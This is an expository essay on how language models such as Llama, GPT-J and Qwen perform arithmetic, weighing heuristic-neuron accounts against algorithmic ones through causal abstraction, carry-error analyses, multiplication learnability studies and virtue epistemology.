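In a much smaller network, reuse extended to new problems. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Some prompts stated both numbers directly, while others assigned them to letters, so the network had to find b before computing b + 19. The researchers withheld about 30% of number pairs from training in every form, and the network still solved 99.4% of test problems that used those pairs. It used the same MLP for both kinds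 of prompt, and the vectors entering that MLP were almost the same in both cases. Researchers can't test Llama on withheld pairs in this way, because they didn't control its training data.

The small network also shows why a shared adding component doesn't guarantee right answers. It learned to add before it learned to look up letters. For part of its training, the adding component already worked, but the network got sums of two letters wrong when b came second because its attention head did not fetch b's value.

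Llama's month errors are similar, except that the failure comes after the addition. Someone who correctly adds 20 and 10 and then names the wrong month has shown that they can add, but not that they can use a calendar. It seems fair to judge Llama the same way. Its answer about twenty months after October is wrong, but the mistake isn't evidence that it can't add.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the problem's format. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 96.9% right in Python code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Llama-3.2-1B got 73.3%, 21.0% and 48.2%, respectively. Some of this variation may come from how the model brings the numbers together. Naganna and colleagues note that the pared-down circuit Mamidanna and colleagues found for direct arithmetic fails on word problems and code. Reliable multiplication therefore requires more than the shared neurons in the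 late layers, since a model that has them can still fail in one format on a problem it solves in another.

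## Whether heuristics and an algorithm are rival findings

One neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B is active when two even numbers give an even sum. It would probably count as a modulo heuristic for even results under the scheme Nikankin and colleagues used. Feucht and colleagues treat the same neuron as the period-2 part of a mechanism that adds numbers on circles.

A simplified version of this neuron shows how both descriptions can fit. Suppose it responds only when both numbers are even and has the same output for all other sums. For numbers from 0 to 300, about 67% of its top-ranked sums would have an even result, enough to pass the 60% threshold for that label. It would score about the same for "the first number is even" and "the second number is even". It would get these three labels whether it contributed to the answer independently or as part of a rotation, because the labels don't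 depend on what later layers do with its output.

The two accounts might conflict, so that at most one of them is right, or they might describe different parts of the model, different operations, or the same mechanism at two levels of detail. Nikankin and colleagues come closest to saying that the accounts conflict, since they conclude that models rely on neither robust algorithms nor memorization.

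Some neurons, such as the one for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, are harder to fit into the rotation account than the one for even sums. If this neuron's activity rose and fell with a period of 100, it would respond just as strongly to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Only a third of its top subtractions would lie in its interval, far too few for the label. One circle therefore could not produce a single band, but a combination of several waves and a straight line could.

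However, this neuron is in layer 24, and Llama-3.1-8B appears to perform addition in layer 18, so the neuron may respond to a result that the model has already computed and help turn it into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this role to the later layers of GPT-J. Many of the clearest heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B are in layers 24 to 31, so they could belong to the last step of an algorithm. This reading is only plausible, because the evidence about layer 18 concerns addition and comes from a slightly later version of the model.

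### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information:

- The computational level states what problem the system solves. For 226 − 68, the problem is to find the difference between two numbers.
- The algorithmic level states how the system solves it. Column subtraction and rotation on circles are different answers at this level.
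- The implementational level states how physical parts carry out the steps. In a language model, this is the level of neurons and weights.

A claim about what one neuron responds to and a claim that the model rotates numbers can both be true, because they describe the model at different levels. But they can also conflict, so someone who makes the rotation claim still has to show that the model's neurons carry out the rotation.

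The algorithmic level can also contain several levels of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training neural networks. Adam is one version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. Whether two systems use the same algorithm can therefore depend on how much detail we include in the description.

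### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to say when a detailed description and a simpler one fit together. The two must agree on what happens normally and on what would happen if we changed something. If L is the network and H is the algorithm, the condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here *i* is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. "Run" gives the resulting state, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. The equation means that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

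For example, if a network answers calendar questions by adding and then converting the sum to a month, changing its internal representation of the sum from 14 to 9 should change the answer from February to September.

One step in the algorithm may correspond to several neurons, none of which performs it alone. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has to decide whether two inputs are the same. Two of its neurons compute

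h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The first neuron responds when the first input is larger, and the second when the second input is larger. For the inputs 7 and 4, their values are 3 and 0. For 4 and 7, they are 0 and 3, and for 5 and 5, both are 0. If we examined the neurons separately, we would find two heuristics. Together they carry out one step of an algorithm, because their values are equal only when the inputs are the same.

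The researchers designed this network by hand. In networks trained on a similar task, the steps did not correspond to separate groups of neurons. Each intermediate value was spread across many neurons, so researchers could identify the steps only after rotating the coordinates of a layer's vector space. If language models store a sum in this way, a catalogue of single neurons could miss it.

### Four criteria applied to addition

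These ideas suggest four criteria for calling a set of rules an algorithm:

- The rules cover every case in the domain.
- The system always combines them in the same way.
- Different rules share intermediate values, so that they don't each start again from the original numbers.
- Changing an intermediate value changes the output as the procedure predicts.

A complete lookup table would meet the first two criteria, so the other two are needed to tell it apart from an algorithm.

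Llama-3.1-8B gets nearly every sum of two numbers below 100 right. Its few errors could mean that it has no algorithm, or that it has one and sometimes executes it incorrectly. Missing rules don't seem to be the main problem, since Llama-3-8B has plenty of matching neurons for the sums it gets wrong.

Geiger and colleagues discuss how to describe a network that almost carries out an algorithm. Strictly speaking, it carries out a slightly different one that includes its mistakes. For Llama, this would be addition with a list of exceptions. But the simpler description, plain addition, may predict new cases better, and it lets us call the exceptions mistakes. These are good reasons to prefer it when the errors come from carrying out the simple procedure imprecisely. GPT-J's errors fit that pattern fairly well, since most are exactly 10 too high or too low.

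A language model always adds up its neurons' direct contributions to the logits. The heuristics' lack of order isn't evidence against an algorithm, because some algorithms have steps that can happen in any order, such as finding a sum's remainders on division by several numbers. The test is whether the combined contributions reliably favour the right number, and the voting account doesn't guarantee that they do.

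The two accounts differ most clearly on whether the model's neurons share intermediate values. In a pure bag of heuristics, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 and the neuron for results ending in 8 would each work from the original numbers, with no single representation of the sum for both to use. Feucht and colleagues moved such a representation between plain additions and calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B. A more direct test would change this sum and check whether the range and last-digit neurons in later layers all change to match.

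In intervention experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, swapping an input changed the answer in the way the addition algorithm predicts, but much more reliably for calendar questions than for plain addition. Moving the sum around its circles also required enlarging the circles. The algorithm therefore describes part of the model's computation well, but other information must also affect the answer.

On this evidence, heuristics and an algorithm are compatible explanations of how Llama-3.1-8B adds. Its parity neurons fit both descriptions, and its later range neurons may belong to a different step of the same process. The evidence for GPT-J is less complete, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers.

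### Multiplication and division

The method for addition doesn't work for multiplication. On a circle with period 10, the number 7 is at 252 degrees. To add 8, we turn by the angle for 8. To multiply by 8, we turn by 252 degrees eight times, for a total of 2,016 degrees. That is five full circles plus 216 degrees, which is the position of 6, the last digit of 56. But the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum don't give this result, so a model would need another way to compute it.

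Combining a rough size with an exact last digit is also harder for multiplication than for addition. Suppose a model has only narrowed one number to between 15 and 19 and the other to between 40 and 44. Their sum must be between 55 and 63, so the last digit is enough to identify it. Their product could be anywhere from 600 to 836, and 24 numbers in that range end in 1. If the numbers are 17 and 43, the model has to pick 731 from those 24.

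In whole-number division, the last digits of the two numbers don't determine the last digit of the answer. For example, 45 ÷ 4 gives 11 and 65 ÷ 4 gives 16. This may help explain why Nikankin and colleagues needed a category for division neurons that respond to several unrelated results.

The experiments also provide less evidence about multiplication and division than about addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested multiplication only by 1.5 and division only by 5. These tests show whether GPT-J uses the helix to represent the number that varies, but they can't reveal a general method for combining two numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, so their evidence for a shared intermediate value doesn't extend to multiplication or division.

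Nikankin and colleagues did study all four operations. The high faithfulness of their circuits shows that they found most of the components that matter, but it doesn't show whether those components share intermediate values. The multiplication circuit includes five attention heads in layers 17 to 22, after the heads that bring over the two numbers. The other three circuits have only one such head in total. Multiplication may therefore depend on moving more information between positions in the later layers, which would make it harder to isolate as a few steps.

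A bag of heuristics is currently the better-supported description of how language models multiply and divide, partly because researchers have looked harder for an algorithm in addition than in these operations.

### One abstract algorithm in different networks

The same disagreement is clearer in small networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Some of these networks use the Clock algorithm, which represents the numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another method, called Pizza, which averages the positions of the two points and checks which line through the circle's centre the average lies on.

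For example, if the numbers 0 to 11 are on a clock face, the average of the positions of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the average for 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both averages are on the same line, and both sums leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easier for ordinary neurons to compute than the multiplication Clock requires.

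McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm, their approximate Chinese remainder theorem, in which waves of several frequencies together favour the right number. The algorithm does not specify how a neuron determines which group of numbers contains the answer, and Clock and Pizza do this differently.

McCracken and colleagues had first expected the networks to use exact remainders. With 66 possible answers, a neuron whose wave repeats 11 times responds equally to every sixth number, so it detects a remainder on division by 6. But a network often learned only one frequency of this kind, along with others that did not divide 66 evenly. With 67 possible answers, no wave can pick out exact groups this way, because 67 is prime. The neurons still behaved much the same, each responding most strongly to numbers close together on its own circle.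 McCracken and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to approximate groups.

The account was tested on multi-layer perceptrons and transformers trained with one to four layers. The neurons' inputs were replaced with fitted waves to check whether the networks still gave the right answers. In the multi-layer perceptrons, simple waves in each of the two numbers were enough to keep accuracy at 100%. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in the sum. The frequencies and fitted waves therefore describe the networks well, even though the details of their circuits vary.

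McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level. That seems too high, because any two networks that solve the same problem match at that level. Their finding is interesting because the template also describes how the networks solve it. At a more detailed level, Clock and Pizza are still different algorithms, since only Clock requires multiplication.

The same reasoning could apply to language models. A neuron that responds to a group of numbers containing the answer is both a heuristic and a part of this algorithm. But the small networks learned only modular addition, so finding a unified algorithm in them doesn't show that every heuristic neuron in Llama fits a similar template.

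### When everything is a heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues compare their result with *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), which found that a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello does so with many heuristics. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. We could write one rule for each possible line and call a move legal whenever at least one rule applies. A complete set of these rules would be a bag of heuristics that is never wrong, and it would be reasonable to call it an algorithm.

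Some interpretability researchers have argued more broadly in online discussions that all computation in neural networks consists of simple heuristics whose outputs feed into one another. The main objection is that this claim fits any network if every simple local function counts as a heuristic, even a network that carries out column addition perfectly. Defenders accept that some versions of the claim are unfalsifiable, but they expect the heuristics to be easier to understand than the whole network. Critics reply that simple parts don't make the whole easy to understand, since a computer made of millions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is simple.

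Critics have suggested making the thesis testable by limiting what counts as a heuristic. For example, each heuristic might have to depend on fewer than five earlier ones, or pass on only a small amount of information. Some models would then not count as bags of heuristics.

Another objection came from tests in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When it could write out its working, the model did unusually well with a shift of 13, the most common version of this puzzle, which suggests a special rule. But it also did better with small shifts than with large ones, as we would expect from a general procedure that can make an error at each step. A defender replied that simple rules for moving a letter by one place would produce the same pattern if the model could combine only a limited number of them. This reply defends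 the thesis only by counting a repeated procedure as a bag of heuristics.

### When everything is an algorithm

The claim that a system runs an algorithm can become just as empty if we can match physical states to the steps of a program however we like. A stone warming in the sun would then count as subtracting 68 from 226, because it passes through enough states to match the steps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in 1988 and 1992, respectively. Causal abstraction rules out the simplest version of the problem, because it also requires that changing the stone's state change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

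Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the problem returns if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, because any algorithm for a task can then count as an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

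The proof works because each input produces a different pattern of activity. A flexible enough translation can map each pattern to whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can produce a new pattern that leads the network to the predicted answer. The translation is then performing the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". They proposed an algorithm that first identifies the order of the names and then chooses one of them. With a flexible translation, every swap produced the answer that this algorithm predicts, even in Pythia models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the result could not show that they had learned the algorithm.

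One reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations of the vector space. In the same experiments, linear translations followed the model's progress in training much more closely. Geiger and colleagues note that no one had found a pretrained large language model that stores an intermediate value in a non-linear form. But researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks, so a method restricted to linear translations could miss some real algorithms. Sutter and colleagues add that even linear translations sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

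Another reply is to test the translation on new cases, where it should succeed if it captures how the network works but fail if it merely fits the training cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on some names and tested it on others, it did poorly. Geiger and colleagues also argue that claims about algorithms are best judged by how well they generalize and predict.

A good match under intervention still leaves some questions open. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each value. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, which is perfectly accurate but not very useful. A helpful account therefore has to be simpler than the network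 without hiding the complexity in the translation between the two.

The evidence for addition in Llama-3.1-8B holds up fairly well against this objection. The translations that Feucht and colleagues used were linear and still worked when activity moved between tasks. In GPT-J, the shuffled helix failed, which shows that not every translation works. If someone found an algorithm for multiplication only through a flexible non-linear translation, the evidence would be much weaker until that translation worked on numbers it had not been trained on.

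## Errors with carries, long numbers and multiplication

A procedure for addition should work for numbers of any length, so long sums are a good test of how far a model's mechanism extends. Much of the difficulty comes from carries. A carry is the amount that one column of a sum passes to the column on its left when its digits add up to 10 or more. In 4,997 + 5,006, a carry runs through the whole sum:

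1. In the ones column, 7 + 6 = 13. We write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the tens column, 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. We write 0 and carry 1.
3. In the hundreds column, 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. We write 0 and carry 1.
4. In the thousands column, 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. We write 0 and carry 1, which gives 10,003.

Adding 4,997 and 5,003 gives 10,000, but adding 4,997 and 5,002 gives 9,999, because the ones column adds up to 9 and produces no carry. The first digit of an answer can therefore depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. On paper we work from right to left and know each carry by the time we need it. A language model normally writes the first digit first, so it has to work out in advance whether a carry will reach that digit.

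Llama 3 avoids part of this problem for answers up to 999 because it writes each as one token. The problem returns when an answer needs a second token, and in models that write one digit at a time, it affects every answer of two or more digits.

### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models check only the next column to the right when deciding whether to expect a carry. For 147 + 293, that is enough to get the first digit, because the tens add up to 13 and must produce a carry. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones do. A model that looked no further than the tens would have to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

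They tested this with 100 sums of each kind on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the ones | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| More than 9 | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
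| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Exactly 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the researchers predicted, but both models did much better in the last two rows than the 50% that guessing would give. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model with this look-ahead that guessed on those pairs would get the first digit right 95% of the time overall. Three of the four measured accuracies, which range from 94.6% to 98.0%, are higher, so the models must get some information from further to the right, though not enough to be reliable. The researchers calculated 97.4% instead of 95%, which is close to what they measured, but they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common.

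Llama-3-8B got all the difficult three-digit sums right. It writes the answers to six-digit sums as two tokens of three digits each. It handled carries that began in the hundreds column well, but its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry began in the tens column and had to pass through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

Adding more numbers makes carries larger and harder to anticipate. Llama-3-8B correctly added two three-digit numbers 99.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 95.5% with three numbers, 59.5% with four and 25.9% with five. With four numbers, the look-ahead account still predicts 87.8% accuracy on the first digit, so it probably explains only part of this decline. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

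### Separate circuits for each digit

Carries also complicate the evidence that models work on each digit separately. Baeumel and colleagues studied digit-specific neurons using 1,000 sums without carries. They scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguished between different pairs of digits in a given place, then copied the activity of one place's group of neurons from one sum into another. For example, copying the ones group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the second answer to 573.

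In Llama-3-8B, the answer changed as intended in 51% of attempts for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama-3-70B, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups are also large. On average, 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3-8B belonged to one of them, so the work is divided much less strictly than the word "circuit" suggests.

The researchers then copied the ones group from a sum with a carry, 347 + 415 = 762, into 347 + 231. The new ones digit, 2, comes from 7 + 5 = 12, so column addition would also raise the tens digit and give 582. The model's output moved mostly towards 572. The researchers suggest that a separate mechanism handles carries. Another possible explanation is that the tens group computes its digit from the original numbers while the ones group computes its own, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of a sum's size already includes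 the effect of the carry.

Results from Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, are consistent with a short look-ahead. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, researchers found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank after a few layers, and no group for the ones.

### A carry as a noisy signal

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate carries on a continuous scale. They studied Qwen3-4B, another model that writes one digit at a time, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they define a carry potential

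Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the thousands column of 4,997 + 5,006, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003, so the carry is 1. With 5,002 as the second number, Φ is 0.999 and the carry is 0.

In this account, the model estimates Φ with a small random error and then rounds down. It gets the carry wrong when the error pushes the estimate across a whole number. If σ is the typical size of the error and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

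P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The formula predicts many errors when Φ is close to a whole number and almost none when it is halfway between two. Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors followed this pattern fairly closely (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05. At that noise level, a potential of 1.003 would lead to a wrong carry 48% of the time, while a potential of 1.5 would almost never do so.

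This may also explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than guessing. When the tens digits of two three-digit numbers add to 9, Φ for the hundreds column lies between 0.90 and 1.08, and only some of these values are very close to 1. With σ at 0.05, the formula gives an average accuracy of about 73% on such sums, within the two models' range of 71% to 86%. The noise estimate comes from a different model and much longer sums, so the match could be a coincidence.

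Wen and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside Qwen3-4B, which got 86.3% of digits right. They used probes to read the column's digit sum and the carry from the final layer. The carry seems to be the less reliable of the two, because 96.0% of digits were right when they combined the probe's digit sum with the true carry, but only 90.5% were right when they combined the true digit sum with the probe's carry.

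Another test moved the final vector from its average position for one digit towards its average position for the next, and the answer changed accordingly. This is weaker evidence, because moving the vector at the last layer would probably change the digit whether or not the model had computed a carry.

### Near misses and random errors

If a model picked a wrong digit at random, it would be off by one only two times in nine, counting 0 and 9 as neighbours. A model that is off by one much more often has some information about the right answer. But a model that only roughly estimates the answer's size could also make near misses, such as 10,000 for 10,003. Qwen3-4B's errors are better evidence that a model follows a procedure, because the carry potential predicts where they occur.

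An answer can also have mostly correct digits but be far off in value. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected only one digit. For example, an answer of 658 when the correct sum is 158 has only one wrong digit but is off by 500. Such errors suggest that the model handles the digits at least partly separately.

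Carries don't explain every pattern of errors. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), small networks tested on 20-digit sums made almost all their errors on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. But *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no clear relationship between accuracy and the number of carries. In one group of problems, the model always got the fourth digit wrong because of how the tokenizer had split the numbers. An error this regular is very unlikely to come from guessing, but it has little to do with how hard the sum is.

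Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models became much less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. Failed carries and misaligned columns accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

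The carry errors looked largely like independent random failures. If each carry had a 1% chance of failing, a model would get a sum with 20 carries right only about 82% of the time, even if it used the same method in every column.

### Errors in multiplication

In multiplication, each column can combine several products of digits, so carries can be larger than in addition. For 17 × 43, the ones column is 7 × 3 = 21, so we write 1 and carry 2. The tens column is 1 × 3 + 7 × 4 + 2 = 33, so we write 3 and carry 3. The hundreds column is 1 × 4 + 3 = 7, and the answer is 731.

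When models do arithmetic without writing out their working, their accuracy falls quickly as the numbers get longer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right this way, but that the frontier models of July 2026 could not do five-digit multiplication this way.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the noisy-carry account also works for multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit multiplications. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit multiplications, the account fitted worse than assuming a constant error rate (R² = −1.74). Accuracy was still generally lower on problems with more carries.

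Errors in the tens digit followed a different pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got this digit wrong, it usually still got its parity (odd or even) right. For 17 × 43, which is 731, an error that keeps the parity might be 711 or 751, but not 721 or 741. A randomly chosen wrong digit would have the right parity about 44% of the time.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
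| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models represent parity more reliably than the exact digit. The models may do this by representing numbers on a circle with period 20, because a number's remainder when divided by 20 determines both its last digit and the parity of its tens digit. Feucht and colleagues found neurons with this period in Llama's addition, but nobody has yet looked for them in Qwen's multiplication. The parity pattern is absent from Llama and Gemma, so it isn't a general feature of how models multiply.

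Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the highest columns were more like those in addition. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. Its wrong answers differed from the right ones by an average of 1.1%, so it usually estimated the product's size well even when it got some digits wrong.

### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of complete answers. A 12-layer version did no better. Both networks learned the digits at the ends of the answer but never learned most of those in the middle.

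The middle digits are hardest because they depend on the most information. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the total for column k is

ĉₖ = (the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1

In long multiplication, ĉₖ is the total for column k, including the carry from the column to its right. Its last digit goes into the answer and the rest carries over to the next column. For two four-digit numbers, column 3 (counting from 0 on the right) combines four digit products, and the carry into it depends on six more from the columns to its right.

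Either of two changes to the training solved the problem. In the first, the researchers started with examples that included written working and removed a few more tokens of it in each round, until only the question and answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy. In the second, the examples never included working, but the researchers also trained the network to make ĉₖ readable from two of its attention heads at each step. This network reached 99% accuracy.

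In the first network, each attention head in the first layer collects a pair of digits and stores information about their product at earlier positions in the text. The second layer retrieves the products needed for the current column. The network also represents digits with Fourier features, which were not apparent in the network that failed.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, got a similar improvement by putting spaces between digits. They trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on the same task. It got 1% of answers right without spaces, in a single run, and 78% to 89% right with spaces, across three runs.

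The network writes the leading digit first, so it has to work out each carry before it writes the column the carry comes from. It represents the carry into each column as an angle on a ring, at the space just before that column's digit. For one middle column, copying the activity at this space from another problem made the network answer as if it had the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. The researchers matched the problems so that the digit products in that column had nearly the same sum, so a successful copy could have transferred either the carry or the column's total. The remaining errors were almost always off by one.

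### Whether the limit lies in the architecture or the training

The clearest evidence on four-digit multiplication comes from Bai and colleagues, who raised a two-layer transformer's accuracy from less than 1% to 99% by adding an extra training signal. The architecture could therefore represent a solution that ordinary training had failed to find. Ordinary training may work better at larger scale, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95%. The effect of separators is harder to interpret because each space gives the network another position at which to compute.

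Both studies used numbers of a fixed length, and a general procedure would also have to work on longer ones. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication seems to require information from distant digits only because of how models receive the numbers. Wei arranged the products of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell using only its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to six binary digits, the network made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 digits, by repeating the same update about 4,100 times.

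Small transformers also learned to perform a single update perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on larger grids. This suggests that architecture affects whether a network can handle numbers of any length. But the transformers were tiny, and the grid gave every network the digit products in advance, so the result is weak evidence of what a large language model could learn. The successful network could also take more steps for longer numbers. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can take more steps only by producing more tokens.

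### Working written out in text

When Satariyan and colleagues let their network write out its steps, it reached 100% accuracy. Writing down each digit means a model doesn't have to work out a long chain of carries in advance, but it still has to complete each step in a single pass. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that wrote correct partial products but then had to add as many as nine of them at once. It got none of the multi-digit multiplications right, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly.

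Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied column addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published copies from several stages of training. After learning from general text, the model learned to imitate example answers, then to produce preferred answers, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems with checkable solutions. Dalton compared the versions from the last three stages on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. On problems where the final version completed responses both with and without written working, the working raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The changes in the two earlier versions were not statistically significant.

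The final version also wrote more useful working. The earlier versions answered more accurately when Dalton gave them the final version's working than when they used their own. But the study does not establish that working helps the final version more than it helps the first, because the difference between their gains could be due to chance.

Dalton then tested whether the final version uses the carries it writes. Preventing the model from reading a step that applied a carry disrupted the corresponding digit about as often as hiding a random step. Also hiding the previous step, where the model had worked out the carry, caused significantly more disruption than hiding a random pair of steps. The model therefore seems to rely on the written carry but can recover it if one mention remains. The disruption also affected other digits, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the carry.

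Probes could also read carries from the model's internal activity, but Dalton could not reliably control the carries by changing that activity. In one experiment, swapping the activity that seemed to represent a carry produced the predicted answer in only 12.5% of cases.

Other results suggest that the procedure is not fully general. Across both kinds of response, the final version got only 72.8% of six-digit sums right. The three versions did best on sums with one long chain of carries, at 97% to 100%, and worst on sums that only looked as if they had one, at 66% to 74%. The long-chain sums may be familiar, since 9999 + 1 appears in the model's training data. The final version's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% when it had to write the answer from right to left, as people do in column addition, and to 56.3% when a vertical bar separated the digits of the numbers being added. Separators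 may therefore help only models that have trained with them.

A model can in principle carry out a unified algorithm in text even if it relies on heuristics for each step. In column addition of two numbers, each step involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. A lookup table could cover all of them, and the procedure would work for numbers of any length if the model copied the digits correctly and took the steps in order. A child who has memorized the one-digit sums adds long numbers the same way.

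It is less certain whether Olmo does this. It depends on written carries, as we would expect if it used column addition, but its errors show that it doesn't follow the procedure reliably. A more direct test would be to change a written carry from 1 to 0 and check whether the next digit falls by one while the digits already written stay the same.

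## Whether a competence needs a single procedure behind it

A model might subtract by adding up the contributions of heuristic neurons, while a person uses column subtraction. Whether the model deserves as much credit for a right answer as the person depends on what a competence is. The most detailed account of competence comes from virtue epistemology, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge when it is true because of the believer's own abilities.

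### Accurate, adroit and apt

The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares believing with archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. It can be both and still succeed by luck, for example if one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. A shot is apt only if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. According to a review of his 2007 book *A Virtue Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the most basic kind of knowledge is a belief that is accurate because it is adroit.

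These terms apply only to something with an aim, and it is doubtful that a language model intends anything. But Sosa doesn't require the aim to be intended. He says in Marshall's interview *The Virtue Epistemologists* (2016) that an aim can be functional, as when our perceptual systems represent our surroundings without our deciding to. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz report a similar argument about models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Some philosophers hold that an internal state gets its function from a history of selection for certain effects, and training is a form of selection. On that view, a neuron whose function is to detect results ending in 8 makes an error if it responds to 157.

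Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed, reliably enough, when one tries. A complete competence has three parts: the seat (the innermost competence), the shape (the performer's overall inner state) and the situation (the external circumstances), as described in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021). For example, a drowsy driver still has the seat but is in poor shape, while an alert driver in a hurricane is in a poor situation.

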